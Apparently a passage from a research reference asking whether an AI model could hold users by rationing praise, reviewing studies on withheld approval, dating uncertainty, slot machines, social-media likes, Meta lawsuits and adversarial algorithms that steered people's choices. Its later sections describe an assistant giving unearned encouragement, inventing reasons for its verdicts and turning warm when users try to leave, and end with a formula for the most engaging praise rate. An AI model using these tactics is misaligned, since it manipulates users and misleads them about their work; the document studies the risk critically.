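The women liked her best when she was critical at first and then became positive, even though she said fewer nice things about them than when she was positive throughout. This is the best-known evidence that approval has more force after it has been withheld.

The experiment gives only weak support to rationing approval. The student changed her mind only once, whereas an assistant that keeps alternating has to turn cool about as often as it turns warm. Compared with steady praise, turning cool lowered liking by 5.55 points, while turning warm raised it by only 1.25.

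Some teams that tried to repeat the experiment found the same pattern, while others found that people liked whoever had praised them most. In 1976, Ellen Berscheid and colleagues reported that people who heard only one evaluator liked the one who turned from criticism to praise more, but people who could compare the two preferred the one who praised them throughout. Similarly, in the experiment with the two money buttons, irregular reward did badly when a good steady alternative was available. This would be a problem for an assistant that rations approval if its users also had access to a friendlier one.

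### Uncertain liking

Research on dating has tested unpredictability more directly. In *He Loves Me, He Loves Me Not*, Whitchurch, Wilson and Gilbert (2010) told 47 women students that men at other universities had seen their Facebook profiles and rated how well they would get along. Each woman then looked at the profiles of four of these men, all invented. One group heard that these men had liked them best, another that the men had given them average ratings, and the third that it could be either.

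The women in the uncertain group found the men most attractive, averaging 0.57 on a standardised index, compared with 0.12 for women who knew the men liked them best and −0.62 for women who knew the ratings were average. If uncertainty itself had no appeal, the uncertain group should have scored between the other two. The uncertain women also said the men had popped into their heads more often, averaging 5.07 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.56 for the women who knew they were liked best. Whitchurch and colleagues suspect that people who keep thinking about someone infer that they like that person, but call their evidence for this step tentative.

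The key comparison, between uncertain and certain liking, only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), and later studies haven't consistently reproduced the result. *Playing Hard to Get* (McCord, 2017), a master's thesis, describes a similar experiment with 63 men and women using an imitation of the dating app Tinder. Uncertainty had no significant effect on how attractive they found the other person, or on how far their pupils widened. *Further Exploring the Relation Between Uncertainty and Attraction* (Montoya, Faiella and colleagues, 2015) reports two studies with conflicting results. In the first, people preferred those whose liking for them was certain. In the second, uncertainty increased attraction, apparently because people wanted to resolve it. If so, the attraction might fade once they had their answer.

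Other researchers found that uncertainty puts people off. In the first of six studies in *Are you into me?* (Birnbaum, Kanat-Maymon and colleagues, 2018), 101 students chatted online with a stranger who was working for the researchers. According to the University of Rochester's *Uncertainty in a date dampens interest in a mate*, each student then sent a last message and learned either that the stranger had left one for them too or that there was no message. Those with a message waiting rated the stranger's desirability at 3.15 out of 5, and those without one at 2.73. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of certainty, because a waiting message is also a sign of approval.

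Across the first four studies, Birnbaum and colleagues found that uncertainty did harm only when the other person seemed uninterested. This may explain why the two teams disagree. At worst, Whitchurch's women had received an average rating from a stranger, while Birnbaum's students might have lost the interest of someone they had talked to. An assistant that leaves out praise but stays helpful is more like the first case than the second. Users of an assistant that turns curt are closer to Birnbaum's students, and may protect themselves by leaving.

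### Does steady warmth wear off?

Whitchurch and colleagues suggest that certainty might be less exciting because once people are sure that somebody likes them, they explain it to themselves and get used to it. If users get used to an assistant's warmth in the same way, making it unpredictable might keep it exciting.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that people get used to warmth from an AI. They made five versions of a language model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship, by directly adjusting its internal activity. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point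 scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, partly because the warm versions had become less appealing and partly because people had come to like the cold ones more.

The fading appeal of warmth leaves open whether another pattern would work better, but it doesn't show that rationing would. Each person's assistant kept the same warmth setting throughout, so the study didn't test deliberate variation. People liked a moderately warm setting best, and a company could copy that without making its assistant unpredictable. The fading appeal also didn't weaken people's attachment to the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues found that users of those versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and that this sadness grew over the month. Steady warmth is apparently enough for a company to get users attached.

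### Attachment in abusive relationships

Writers who worry about intermittent affection often cite research on people who stay attached to abusive partners. In *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships*, Dutton and Painter (1993) interviewed 75 women soon after they had left such relationships and again six months later. Fifty had suffered physical violence. The strongest predictors of how attached a woman still felt to her former partner were features of the relationship, especially how intermittent the abuse had been and how the balance of power had shifted.

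This is serious evidence about abusive relationships, but it can't establish that intermittency causes attachment. The women were describing the past, and those who still felt attached may have remembered more good periods, which would make the abuse look more intermittent. All of them had left, so the sample provides little evidence about women who stayed. The intermittent treatment they described was also abuse, which brings fear and dependence. *Contemporary Review of Empirical and Clinical Studies of Trauma Bonding* notes that no explanation of such bonds is widely accepted, and that Dutton and Painter's theory requires a marked imbalance of power. An assistant that responds coolly to an essay has no comparable power over its user.

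The University of Cambridge's *Study shows how domestic abusers build 'trauma bonds' with victims* quotes a woman from later interviews whose partner would suddenly switch from loving to cold, and who spent hours wondering what she had done to cause it. People look for reasons behind approval, and may keep looking for a long time when it is arbitrary. This may carry over to approval from AI assistants.

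### What people can learn from selective praise

There is a simpler explanation for why people value approval that isn't automatic: they can learn something from it. Suppose that good and bad essays are equally common, and that a reader praises 80 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 100 essays, the reader praises 40 good ones and 10 bad ones. Before the verdict, any given essay had a 50 per cent chance of being good. Afterwards, a praised essay has an 80 per cent chance, because 40 of the 50 praised essays are good. In general, when good and bad work are equally common:

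P(good, given praise) = share of good work praised / (share of good work praised + share of bad work praised)

| Good work praised | Bad work praised | All work praised | Chance that praised work is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 8% | 2% | 5% | 80% |

Scarcity by itself does not make praise more informative. A reader who praises a random tenth of everything is as uninformative as one who praises nearly all of it. Praise from the reader in the last row, who hardly ever gives it, is no better a guide than praise from the reader in the first, because its informativeness depends only on the ratio between the first two columns. But people who praise rarely often praise selectively, so it is reasonable to take rare praise more seriously.

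This could account for some of the results above. Aronson and Linder's critic showed she could hold a low opinion before she gave a high one. Whitchurch and colleagues also mention a 1973 study in which men were most attracted to a woman who was keen on them but not on other men. They were less attracted to a woman who was keen on everyone or to one who was keen on nobody, which suggests that they valued being chosen.

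Rationed approval can seem as credible as honest selectivity, as in the ten-essay example. Users who can't judge their own work can't tell the honest reader in the first row from the arbitrary one in the third, since both praise half of what they get. If users think the two are equally likely, praise should raise their estimate that an essay is good to 65 per cent, halfway between 80 and 50. If the reader is the arbitrary one, the true figure is still 50. The flatterer in the second row is much easier to detect, being about 40 times as likely as the honest reader to praise exactly nine essays out of ten.

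The credibility an assistant gains by rationing praise lasts only until the user gets a verdict from somewhere else, such as an editor or an exam. Until then, the assistant can at best seem honest. If people come back because praise is informative, they should return to an honest assistant at least as often, and its advice will improve their essays more.

But praise can't appeal only because it is informative, since Fogg and Nass's volunteers enjoyed flattery that they knew to be empty. Marketing researchers found something similar with a flattering leaflet from a shop. According to HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university that publicised the work, people consciously discounted the compliments because the motive was obvious, but they also kept a more favourable gut reaction. Undeserved agreement can also change what people believe. In Cheng (2025), people who discussed real conflicts with a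 sycophantic chatbot came away surer that they had been right. If praise is pleasant whether or not it is informative, though, a flattering assistant gains most because it gives more of it. An assistant that rations praise would beat both the flatterer and the honest assistant only if unpredictability were itself attractive. The most direct evidence on this comes from the dating studies, which disagree.

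### Who is more sensitive

Some people respond more strongly to approval than others. *Interpersonal attraction as a function of the accuracy of personal evaluations* cites a 1965 finding that people with low self-esteem are more drawn to those who judge them favourably. Medical Economics reports that the shop's leaflet worked better on students who had just criticised themselves and less well on those who had affirmed their own worth. According to the review *The role of the striatum in social behavior*, a good reputation raises activity in the striatum in most people but not in people diagnosed with autism.

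These differences concern approval in general, so people who are hungry for praise needn't respond better when it is unpredictable, and they might find the cool replies harder to bear. There is a little evidence on uncertainty itself. Whitchurch and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which making people more anxious about their attachment to someone increased their attraction to that person. *Sexual arousal creates "tunnel vision"* (Birnbaum, 2026) describes three experiments in which aroused volunteers were more likely to read a stranger's mixed signals as interest. The effect disappeared in a fourth experiment, which used a blunt rejection. In pilot tests, people had often failed to register a rejection when it came with compliments. Someone who badly wants an assistant's approval might likewise remember the warm replies and overlook the cool ones, if the cool ones weren't too plain.

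Other people seem to dislike uncertainty of any kind. McCord describes a 1986 theory that divides people into those who seek uncertainty and those who avoid it. If that is right, an average effect near zero could hide the fact that some users return more often to an erratic assistant while others give up on it. A company would then gain nothing overall by giving everyone the same erratic assistant, but it might gain by adapting the pattern of approval to each user.

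## What do gambling machines and social media show about variable rewards?

People who argue that unpredictable rewards keep customers usually point to slot machines and social media. Both products keep some people using them for longer than is good for them. But they have many other features that could explain this, so the most useful studies changed one feature and recorded what people did next.

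### How a slot machine pays

Slot machines use a random-ratio schedule, on which every play has the same chance of paying out, whatever happened before. *Unpredictable Drug Access and its Relevance for Substance Use Disorders*, a review of research on drug-taking, gives the example of a random ratio of 20, on which each response has a 5 per cent chance of reward. Popular accounts often say that slot machines use a variable-ratio schedule, which is nearly right, but on that schedule the experimenter decides in advance how many responses each reward will take.

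Suppose one machine pays out after 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 plays, with each number equally likely, and another has a 5 per cent chance of paying out on each play. Both pay out once every 20 plays on average.

| Losses since the last payout | Chance that the next play pays (variable ratio) | Chance that the next play pays (random ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% |
| 9 | 20% | 5% |
| 19 | 33% | 5% |
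| 29 | 100% | 5% |

A gambler who feels that a win is due after a long losing run would be right on the first machine but wrong on the second. The second machine can also have much longer waits. About one in 22 lasts more than 60 plays (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046), while the first machine always pays within 30 plays.

*The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) describes how a modern slot machine generates its results. A number generator runs through about 4.3 billion values at roughly 1,000 a second. When a player bets, the machine takes the current value and displays the matching reel positions. Because the reels only illustrate a result the machine already has, designers have a lot of freedom over what a loss looks like.

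It is less clear that the schedule itself keeps gamblers playing. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* describes research in which frequent gamblers took longer to stop than recreational gamblers once the rewards ended, but notes that the evidence on partial reinforcement in gambling is sparse. Years of gambling may have made these people persistent, or persistent people may be more likely to become frequent gamblers.

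The industry's intentions are better documented. *Vitality structures in 'addictive' game design* quotes Skinner's remark from the 1950s that the power of such schedules had "long been known to the proprietors of gambling establishments". The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll later interviewed machine designers and heavy gamblers in Las Vegas for her book *Addiction by Design* (2012). Designers told her about their efforts to increase what the industry calls time on device. But many of the gamblers said they played more to stay absorbed, in a state they called the zone, than to win, which is quite different from the usual picture of a gambler in suspense over a rare jackpot. Frequent small payouts suit these players well because their money lasts longer.

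### Near misses

On a slot machine where three cherries win, two cherries and a lemon look like a near miss. Skinner suggested in 1953 that near misses encourage people to keep playing, and observed that "this reinforcement costs the owner of the device nothing". Some machines show more near misses than the odds alone would produce. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, a systematic review, explains that these machines use virtual reels, which make jackpot symbols more likely to stop just beside the winning line.

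A basketball player whose shot hits the rim can use that near miss to adjust the next shot, but a near miss on a slot machine gives no information about the next play. Pisklak and colleagues therefore asked why near misses should reinforce gambling, and found surprisingly weak experimental evidence that they do. Near misses change people's heart rate, skin conductance and reported feelings, but few experiments have measured whether people gamble for longer, and their results conflict.

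In one of the most cited studies of near misses, from 2001, Kassinove and Schare gave people near misses on 15, 30 or 45 per cent of plays, then removed both wins and near misses. The groups went on to play an average of 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7 more times, respectively. The spread within the 30 per cent group was larger than its average, so a few people who played for a very long time could account for the result. Other researchers tried to reproduce it in three experiments, but only one showed any effect of near misses on persistence, and in that experiment people persisted longest at a rate of 66 per cent. Later writers have still treated 30 per cent as the established ideal rate, and *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*, a 2026 paper, explains why it works best.

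Another well-known experiment, from 2003, has a different problem. Côté and colleagues gave volunteers 48 plays with 12 near misses and 9 wins, and then stopped the wins. People who continued to see near misses played for longer than people who didn't. But during the first 48 plays, every win had come right after a near miss. Because 9 of the 12 near misses were followed by a win, the volunteers had good reason to think that a near miss meant a 75 per cent chance of winning on the next play, which is not true of any ordinary slot machine.

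Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own experiments. In one, 296 students started with 50 cents and paid 5 cents a play for a one-in-five chance of winning 40 cents. They gained 3 cents a play on average, whereas casino players lose money on average. After 300 plays, the wins stopped without warning. Some students then saw near misses, with the first two of three circles lit, while others saw far misses, with only the last two lit. Among the 178 students who reached this stage, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how long they kept playing (p = 0.148). Two similar experiments with eight pigeons each gave results in opposite directions, neither significant.

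Their last experiment suggests that tests of this kind may be poor at detecting substitute rewards. Pigeons learned that a coloured circle meant food was coming, and almost all their pecks at the two signals went to it. If anything in these experiments could act as a substitute reward, the circle should have. Yet once the food stopped, the birds persisted no longer when they saw the circle on 80 per cent of trials than when they saw it on 20 per cent. This result weakens the classic studies, but it also means that the null results with near misses don't rule out an effect in a real casino. A study of electronic roulette that used casino records found no sign that near misses made 36 players bet more often or play for longer.

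### Losses that look like wins

Many newer slot machines let people bet on several lines of symbols at once. In an example from *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play*, a player bets one cent on each of 20 lines and gets 15 cents back. The player has lost 5 cents, but the machine plays much the same sounds and animations as it does for a win. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win, and it is common with 20 lines. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* reports that one machine paid something on 15.4 per cent of spins when people bet on a single line, and on 47.9 per cent when they bet on 20.

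Many people respond to disguised losses as if they were wins. *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots* describes an experiment by Mike Dixon and colleagues in which novices' skin responded as strongly to disguised losses as to real wins, and more strongly than to ordinary losses. Other studies have also found that at least some players count disguised losses as wins, so this effect has held up better than the near-miss effect. The way the machine presents these losses seems to cause it. In *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) replaced the cheerful sound with a negative one, and people then treated disguised losses more like losses, judging by how long they paused before the next spin.

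This is evidence that people respond to apparent rewards, but it doesn't isolate the effect of unpredictability. Raising the rate of apparent wins from 15 to 48 per cent makes them about three times as common, but it also brings the odds close to even, where each spin is hardest to predict. Either change could make the game more appealing. An assistant could disguise criticism in a similar way by opening every reply with "What a great start!" before explaining that a user's essay has no argument, but this would be ordinary flattery because the opening never varies.

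### Speed and early wins

Gambling researchers generally regard fast, continuous games as the most harmful, partly because people lose money faster on them. If a machine keeps 10 per cent of what people bet, someone who bets 50 cents a spin loses $15 an hour at 300 spins an hour and $30 at 600. Speed can therefore double the harm even if nobody plays for longer. *Understanding the psychology of mobile gambling* points out that lotteries are among the most popular forms of gambling although people often wait days for a result, so a game doesn't have to be fast to bring people back.

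Gamblers' stories often begin with an early win. Pisklak and colleagues gave every student in their experiment wins on the first, fifth and eleventh plays, to prevent anyone from going broke at the start. Despite these wins and odds in their favour, 118 of the 296 students left before the 300th play, when they would have earned the most. A good start and an unpredictable schedule are therefore not enough to keep people playing when they have something better to do. The experiment can't show how many would have left without the early wins, because every student had them.

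### Do likes keep people posting?

Social media is closer to an AI assistant than gambling machines are, because the reward is approval. The number of likes people get on their photographs varies from one post to the next.

*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) tested whether likes affect posting the way food affects animals' lever pressing. The study analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people. About half were Instagram users, with an average of 418 posts each. The others posted pictures on discussion sites about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening, where people have less to gain financially from popularity.

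They measured the time between one post and the next. In their model, a user who posts too soon pays in effort, since taking and uploading pictures is work. A user who waits too long misses likes that another post would have earned. A simple version of this trade-off gives the cost of waiting for a time τ as:

cost = C / τ + R × τ

The best wait between posts, τ, is the square root of C / R, where C is how much effort posting takes and R is the average rate at which the user expects likes. If C is 16 and R is 1, the best wait is four days, and if R rises to 4, it falls to two. The user has to learn R. After each post, a prediction error shifts their estimate of R and how long they wait before posting again.

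This model explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning for about 70 per cent of Instagram users. When a user's estimated rate of reward was high, the next post came about 18 per cent sooner, a difference of roughly eight hours. On the three discussion sites, posts came 8, 16 and 18 per cent sooner. Lindström and colleagues sorted people by how they learned into four groups, one of which hardly responded to likes. On Instagram, each like seemed to matter less to people with many followers.

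Records like these can't fully show whether likes make people post more often. Someone who has just taken up photography, for example, may post more often and also get more likes because the pictures are good. To test for cause, Lindström and colleagues had 176 people post memes for 25 minutes and receive likes that seemed to come from other participants. Each post got between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. People waited about 11 per cent longer between posts in the half with fewer likes (p = 0.013).

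Lindström and colleagues write that their results support the popular comparison of social media to a Skinner box, a cage where a rat presses a lever for food. That seems fair, but a Skinner box can deliver food on any schedule. Their experiment raised the average number of likes from 4.5 to 14.5 without changing how unpredictable they were, since both ranges contain ten equally likely numbers. Relative to the average, likes were more predictable in the half with the higher average, when people posted faster.

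The simple formula also does not account for unpredictability. Someone who always gets 10 likes and someone who gets 0 or 20 at random should wait about equally long. If anything, the second should wait slightly longer, because a drop in the estimate of R lengthens the wait more than an equal rise shortens it. An experiment on rationed approval would need to compare these two cases directly. The study better supports giving users more approval, as a flattering assistant would, than giving it unpredictably, as a rationing one would.

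Likes also explain only part of why people post. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) analysed posts by 2,696 users of Twitter, now X, and compared seven models based on reward, habit or both. In the habit model, people post about as often as they have been posting recently, whatever response they get. A mixture of reward and habit fitted best. The researchers found the same in a second group of users, after publishing their analysis plan in advance. People who posted more often showed more signs of habit. Younger people and women adjusted more to likes than older people and men did.

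Turner and colleagues mention that intermittent rewards might strengthen habits, but they didn't test this. If frequent users post mainly out of habit, then changing the pattern of likes should affect them less than it affects other users. A company that rationed approval to influence people might therefore influence newer or less regular users most.

### Changing when people see approval

A few field studies have changed how people receive notifications or likes, although none quite tested rationing. In 2019, Nicholas Fitz and colleagues reported an experiment with 237 smartphone users. Some got notifications as usual, others got them in batches at predictable times, and others got none. People who received three batches a day felt more attentive, were in a better mood and felt more in control of their phones than people whose notifications arrived as usual. Those who got none had few of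 these benefits and felt more anxious about missing something.

Batching notifications is a good way to study timing because people still get all their messages. But feeling better is a different outcome from coming back more often, since people might dislike unpredictable notifications and still check their phones more because of them. The people who got no notifications felt anxious, which suggests that silence can also create some urge to check.

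Instagram experimented with approval more directly in 2019, when it began hiding like counts from some users. Monash Lens' *Thumbs down* quoted a researcher who expected likes to keep their value at first, because people would find other ways to judge how popular their posts were. In 2021 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said hiding counts had changed people's feelings and use of the app less than the company had expected. Instagram then let users choose whether to hide them. Mosseri was summarising his own company's trial, which mainly hid the counts on other people's posts. Users could still look up their own, so the trial didn't take away the approval they were thought to be posting for.

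### Did Instagram hold back likes?

A social media platform that delayed likes on purpose would come closest to rationing approval, and many people believe Instagram has done this. In January 2018 Canada's *Globe and Mail* quoted Matt Mayberry, who worked at the California startup Dopamine Labs. He said it was common knowledge in the industry that Instagram at first showed certain users only a fraction of their likes, so that they would be disappointed and soon check again.

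Day reports in *Instagram CTO Denies Tactics that Deliberately Exploit Human Psychology* that Mike Krieger, Instagram's co-founder and chief technology officer, denied the claim on Twitter. He attributed any delay between a like and its notification to the way the company copies and updates data across its computers. Such delays are common in large systems, so users can't conclude from a burst of likes that anyone planned it.

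Mayberry ran business development at Dopamine Labs, which sold code meant to make apps more engaging, so he had a commercial reason to present such techniques as effective and widespread. Day notes that Mayberry hadn't responded to Krieger's denial. An earlier version of the story also came from Dopamine Labs, so it isn't independent of his. In *Do you know where I heard this factoid about Instagram?*, an online forum user remembered an example in which Instagram shows five of a picture's ten likes at once, two a few minutes later and three later still. The user traced it to the American television programme *60 Minutes*, where Ramsay Brown, a co-founder of Dopamine Labs, made the claim.

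Lawsuits have since revealed some internal documents from Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook. Mind Matters' *Facebook and Instagram Allegedly Hook Youngsters with Dopamine Triggering Tactics* (2024) quotes one complaint against the company. According to the complaint, a 2020 presentation called "Teen Fundamentals" noted that "the teenage brain happens to be pretty easy to stimulate", described Instagram as giving teenagers a dopamine hit, and warned that slow or repetitive content bored them.

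If the quotations are accurate, people at Meta were thinking about teenagers' use of Instagram in terms of reward. That makes the claim that Instagram held back likes more believable, but it isn't evidence for it. The presentation's point about repetition concerns content, and a feed can keep surprising people even if likes appear immediately. To prove the claim, someone would need to find the rule in Instagram's software or an experiment in its records, or compare when people gave likes with when the app displayed them. So far the only support for the claim is the word of a company that sold this kind of technique, and the company it accused denies it.

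### What courts and regulators have decided

In early 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge upheld the verdict in June, and Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* puts it at $6 million. Meta appealed in July, according to AP (2026).

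The jury had to decide whether the companies were responsible for one person's injuries, without working out how much of the harm came from unpredictable rewards and how much from endless feeds, notifications or the content itself. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) disputes even the broader conclusion. It argues that experts reject the idea of addiction behind the case, and that the lawyers presented editorial choices about other people's content as product defects.

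A much larger case ended without a verdict. American states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it designed features to make children use its platforms compulsively and misled the public about the risks. The trial began on August 18, 2026, and eight days later the states announced a settlement of up to $17 billion, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026).

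The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms, which needed court approval. Users under 18 would have a default limit of two hours a day and a default block between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta would also stop sending them notifications by default at night and during school hours. It would no longer show them like or reaction counts, though the privacy group EPIC says these would only be hidden by default.

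These terms limit how much teenagers use the apps, when the apps can interrupt them and what they can see. None requires Meta to deliver likes or notifications on a predictable schedule. The states evidently thought other changes mattered more or were easier to enforce. An auditor can check whether a like count is visible much more easily than whether Meta has tuned the timing of likes.

The settlement also doesn't change Meta's reasons for wanting attention. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) argues that holding young people's attention is how an advertising business is supposed to work. The payments are spread over ten years and average at most $1.7 billion a year, compared with Meta's revenue of $201 billion in 2025. According to EPIC, about 30 per cent of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar restrictions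 and making payments of their own.

In 2024 TikTok made a legally binding promise to the European Commission to withdraw a programme in its TikTok Lite app that gave people points for activities such as watching videos. The Commission had been concerned that the programme might be addictive, but it closed the case without finding that TikTok had broken the law. People earned the points under known rules, so the case was about rewarding attention, not about unpredictable rewards. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive and breached European law, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. TikTok could respond before any final decision. The Commission assessed these features together and did not measure the effect of each.

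### From jackpots and likes to an assistant

A 40-cent payout is worth 40 cents even to a gambler who knows the machine is random, so a casino can tell its customers exactly how the machines work and keep most of them. An assistant that rationed approval, however, would probably be much less able to keep users coming back if they understood what it was doing.

An assistant might still have an advantage over a slot machine as long as users don't understand what it is doing. If it tells a user that an essay is "very nearly there" and this is true, the user has good reason to try again, like a basketball player whose shot hit the rim. If the assistant says it regardless of quality, the comment is as uninformative as a near miss on a slot machine, but it still looks like useful feedback. In Côté's experiment, people kept playing when near misses had seemed to predict wins. False encouragement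 might therefore have more effect on someone who takes it for a judgement of their work than ordinary near misses, which fail to keep gamblers playing.

The output of a slot machine's number generator also doesn't depend on who is playing or whether they are about to leave, whereas the rationing assistant in the ten-essay example responds to signs of leaving. None of the gambling experiments tested a rule like that. Such a rule could be more effective than random payouts because it acts just when a person is deciding whether to stay. It could also fail badly if users noticed that the assistant became friendly whenever they said goodbye.

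Users can ask an assistant why it praised one essay and not another. A true answer would help them, as the negative sound helped Scarfe's gamblers recognise a loss. But an assistant can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its verdict. Unlike a slot machine, which can't persuade players that they deserved to lose, an assistant could point to a few real weaknesses in a strong essay and convince its writer that the lukewarm response was fair.

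The evidence on likes has a different limitation, because likes come from people. Lindström's participants believed that others in the session had enjoyed their memes, and a user's friends may like a photograph for reasons that matter outside the app. An assistant's approval gives the user no standing with other people. As described earlier, Reddit users who received awards from an openly automated account became no more active.

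People also use slot machines and AI assistants for different reasons. They would have little reason to play a slot machine without payouts, but someone who gives an assistant an essay usually wants a better essay. A reply without praise can still give them useful corrections, and if the corrections are poor, they may switch to another assistant, however well the first one times its praise. The comparison with gambling fits companion apps better because those apps mainly offer warmth.

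## When would a learning algorithm choose to ration praise?

Engineers decide how often a slot machine pays out, but for an assistant to learn to ration approval, its training algorithm would have to discover that a certain pattern of approval affects people. Algorithms have made similar discoveries in laboratory games where the rewards were small sums of money.

### An algorithm that learned to steer people

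In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained algorithms they called adversaries to steer people towards particular choices. In the first of three tasks, each person chose between two squares 100 times. After each choice, they saw either a sad face or a smiley face, which was worth a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It was trained to make people choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't make the target pay more than the other.

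An algorithm needs far more training at such a game than people could provide. Dezfouli and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had already played with ordinary rewards. They trained the adversary against this imitation, then tested it on 157 new volunteers, who chose the target 70 per cent of the time.

In simulations, the adversary began by rewarding the target square continually. Once the person had settled on that square, the adversary started rewarding it only some of the time. It also assigned rewards to the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it, so those rewards went unseen. If the person chose the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often.

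This looks a lot like rationed approval, with intermittent rewards and a burst of them when someone starts to leave. But the adversary had only 25 rewards to give. According to Dezfouli and colleagues, giving them only some of the time saved some for later without much changing what people chose. An assistant has no limit on how much praise it can give, so it doesn't have this reason to ration it.

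The second task tested timing alone. People had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared on a tenth of the 350 turns. The adversary chose when the rare shape appeared, without seeing how the person responded. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare shape came at random. A schedule can therefore affect people a little even when it doesn't adapt to them.

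The third task comes closest to approval, because it depended on trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The researchers tripled the investment, and the adversary then chose how much to pay back. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible made high repayments at first, cut them sharply once people trusted it, and paid nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75 per cent to draw them in. Its generosity depended on what it could get the person to do next, as the rationing assistant's praise does. However, it gained directly from every unit it kept, whereas an assistant gains nothing by keeping praise to itself. (The researchers trained another adversary to make both sides' earnings equal, and it narrowed the gap, so the method can also serve fair ends.)

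### A competition won by a regular pattern

The task with two squares came from an academic competition. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, invited researchers to design reward schedules under the same equal-reward rule. Entrants could use a mathematical model of how people choose, or psychological rules of thumb. Those in the static track fixed the whole schedule in advance, while those in the dynamic track submitted a program that could respond to each choice. The organisers planned to judge the two tracks separately.

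Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) report in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that mathematical models were the most successful way to shape people's choices. This seems to conflict with the result that Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. Their competition entry, RaCaS, was based on a psychological hunch and drew 69.8 per cent of choices to its target, more than any other entry in either track.

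The two tracks probably explain the conflict. RaCaS competed in the dynamic track, while Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe the organisers' 2023 preprint as an account of the static one. *Behind RaCaS*, an article by one of the designers, reports that their best fixed schedule drew roughly 64 per cent of choices, not significantly different from the static winner's share. So a mathematical model could have produced the best fixed schedule while RaCaS, helped by its ability to react, did best overall.

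RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick") first rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, before making rewards more frequent again towards the end. If a person tried the other option, the sequence paused until they committed to the target again. The designers got the idea from colleagues who tested their earlier schedules and kept saying they had worked out the logic. Sticking to the pattern lost people rewards. They won no more on average than they would have by choosing at random, and those who divided their choices fairly evenly won more (28 rewards compared with 24.6).

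This result complicates the claim that unpredictability attracts people, because making the target predictable should then have made them less likely to choose it. But the experiment doesn't isolate the appeal of regularity. RaCaS also hid the other option's rewards, which made the target seem more rewarding. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that risk aversion could also explain their result. And Dezfouli's adversary reached 70 per cent under the same rule without instructions to be regular.

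An algorithm that experiments with approval might therefore settle on a predictable pattern, unlike a slot machine's. For example, an assistant might praise every third essay, whatever its quality. It would still be rationing approval if the algorithm kept the pattern because it brought users back.

### A small model of praise

These games do not explain why an algorithm that can give unlimited praise would hold any back. The following model, devised for this reference and not fitted to any data, gives one possible reason.

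A user expects approval at rate E, which runs from 0 (never) to 1 (always). The actual rate is q, and E slowly moves towards it. Three things change the chance that the user returns. Expecting approval makes the assistant more attractive and adds c × E. Praise comes as a pleasant surprise of size 1 − E, which adds g times that size. A reply without praise is a disappointment of size E, which subtracts l times that size. So:

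chance of return after praise = base + cE + g(1 − E)

chance of return after no praise = base + cE − lE

Suppose the assistant praises at random. After a while, E settles close to q. A share q of replies then brings a surprise of size 1 − q, and a share 1 − q brings a disappointment of size q. On average, praise changes the chance of return by:

average gain = cq + (g − l)q(1 − q)

The first term favours as much praise as possible. The second is largest when q is one half, where praise is hardest to predict. It helps the assistant only if g is greater than l, which means that surprise pleases the user more than disappointment hurts. If g − l is also greater than c, the best rate is:

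best q = 1/2 + c / (2(g − l))

Otherwise constant praise is best. The table shows the average gain for three imaginary users, all with c = 0.2.

| Share of replies with praise | Enjoys surprise (g = 0.5, l = 0.1) | Feels both equally (g = l = 0.3) | Hates disappointment (g = 0.1, l = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.125 | 0.05 | −0.025 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.225 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 90% | 0.216 | 0.18 | 0.144 |
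| 100% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

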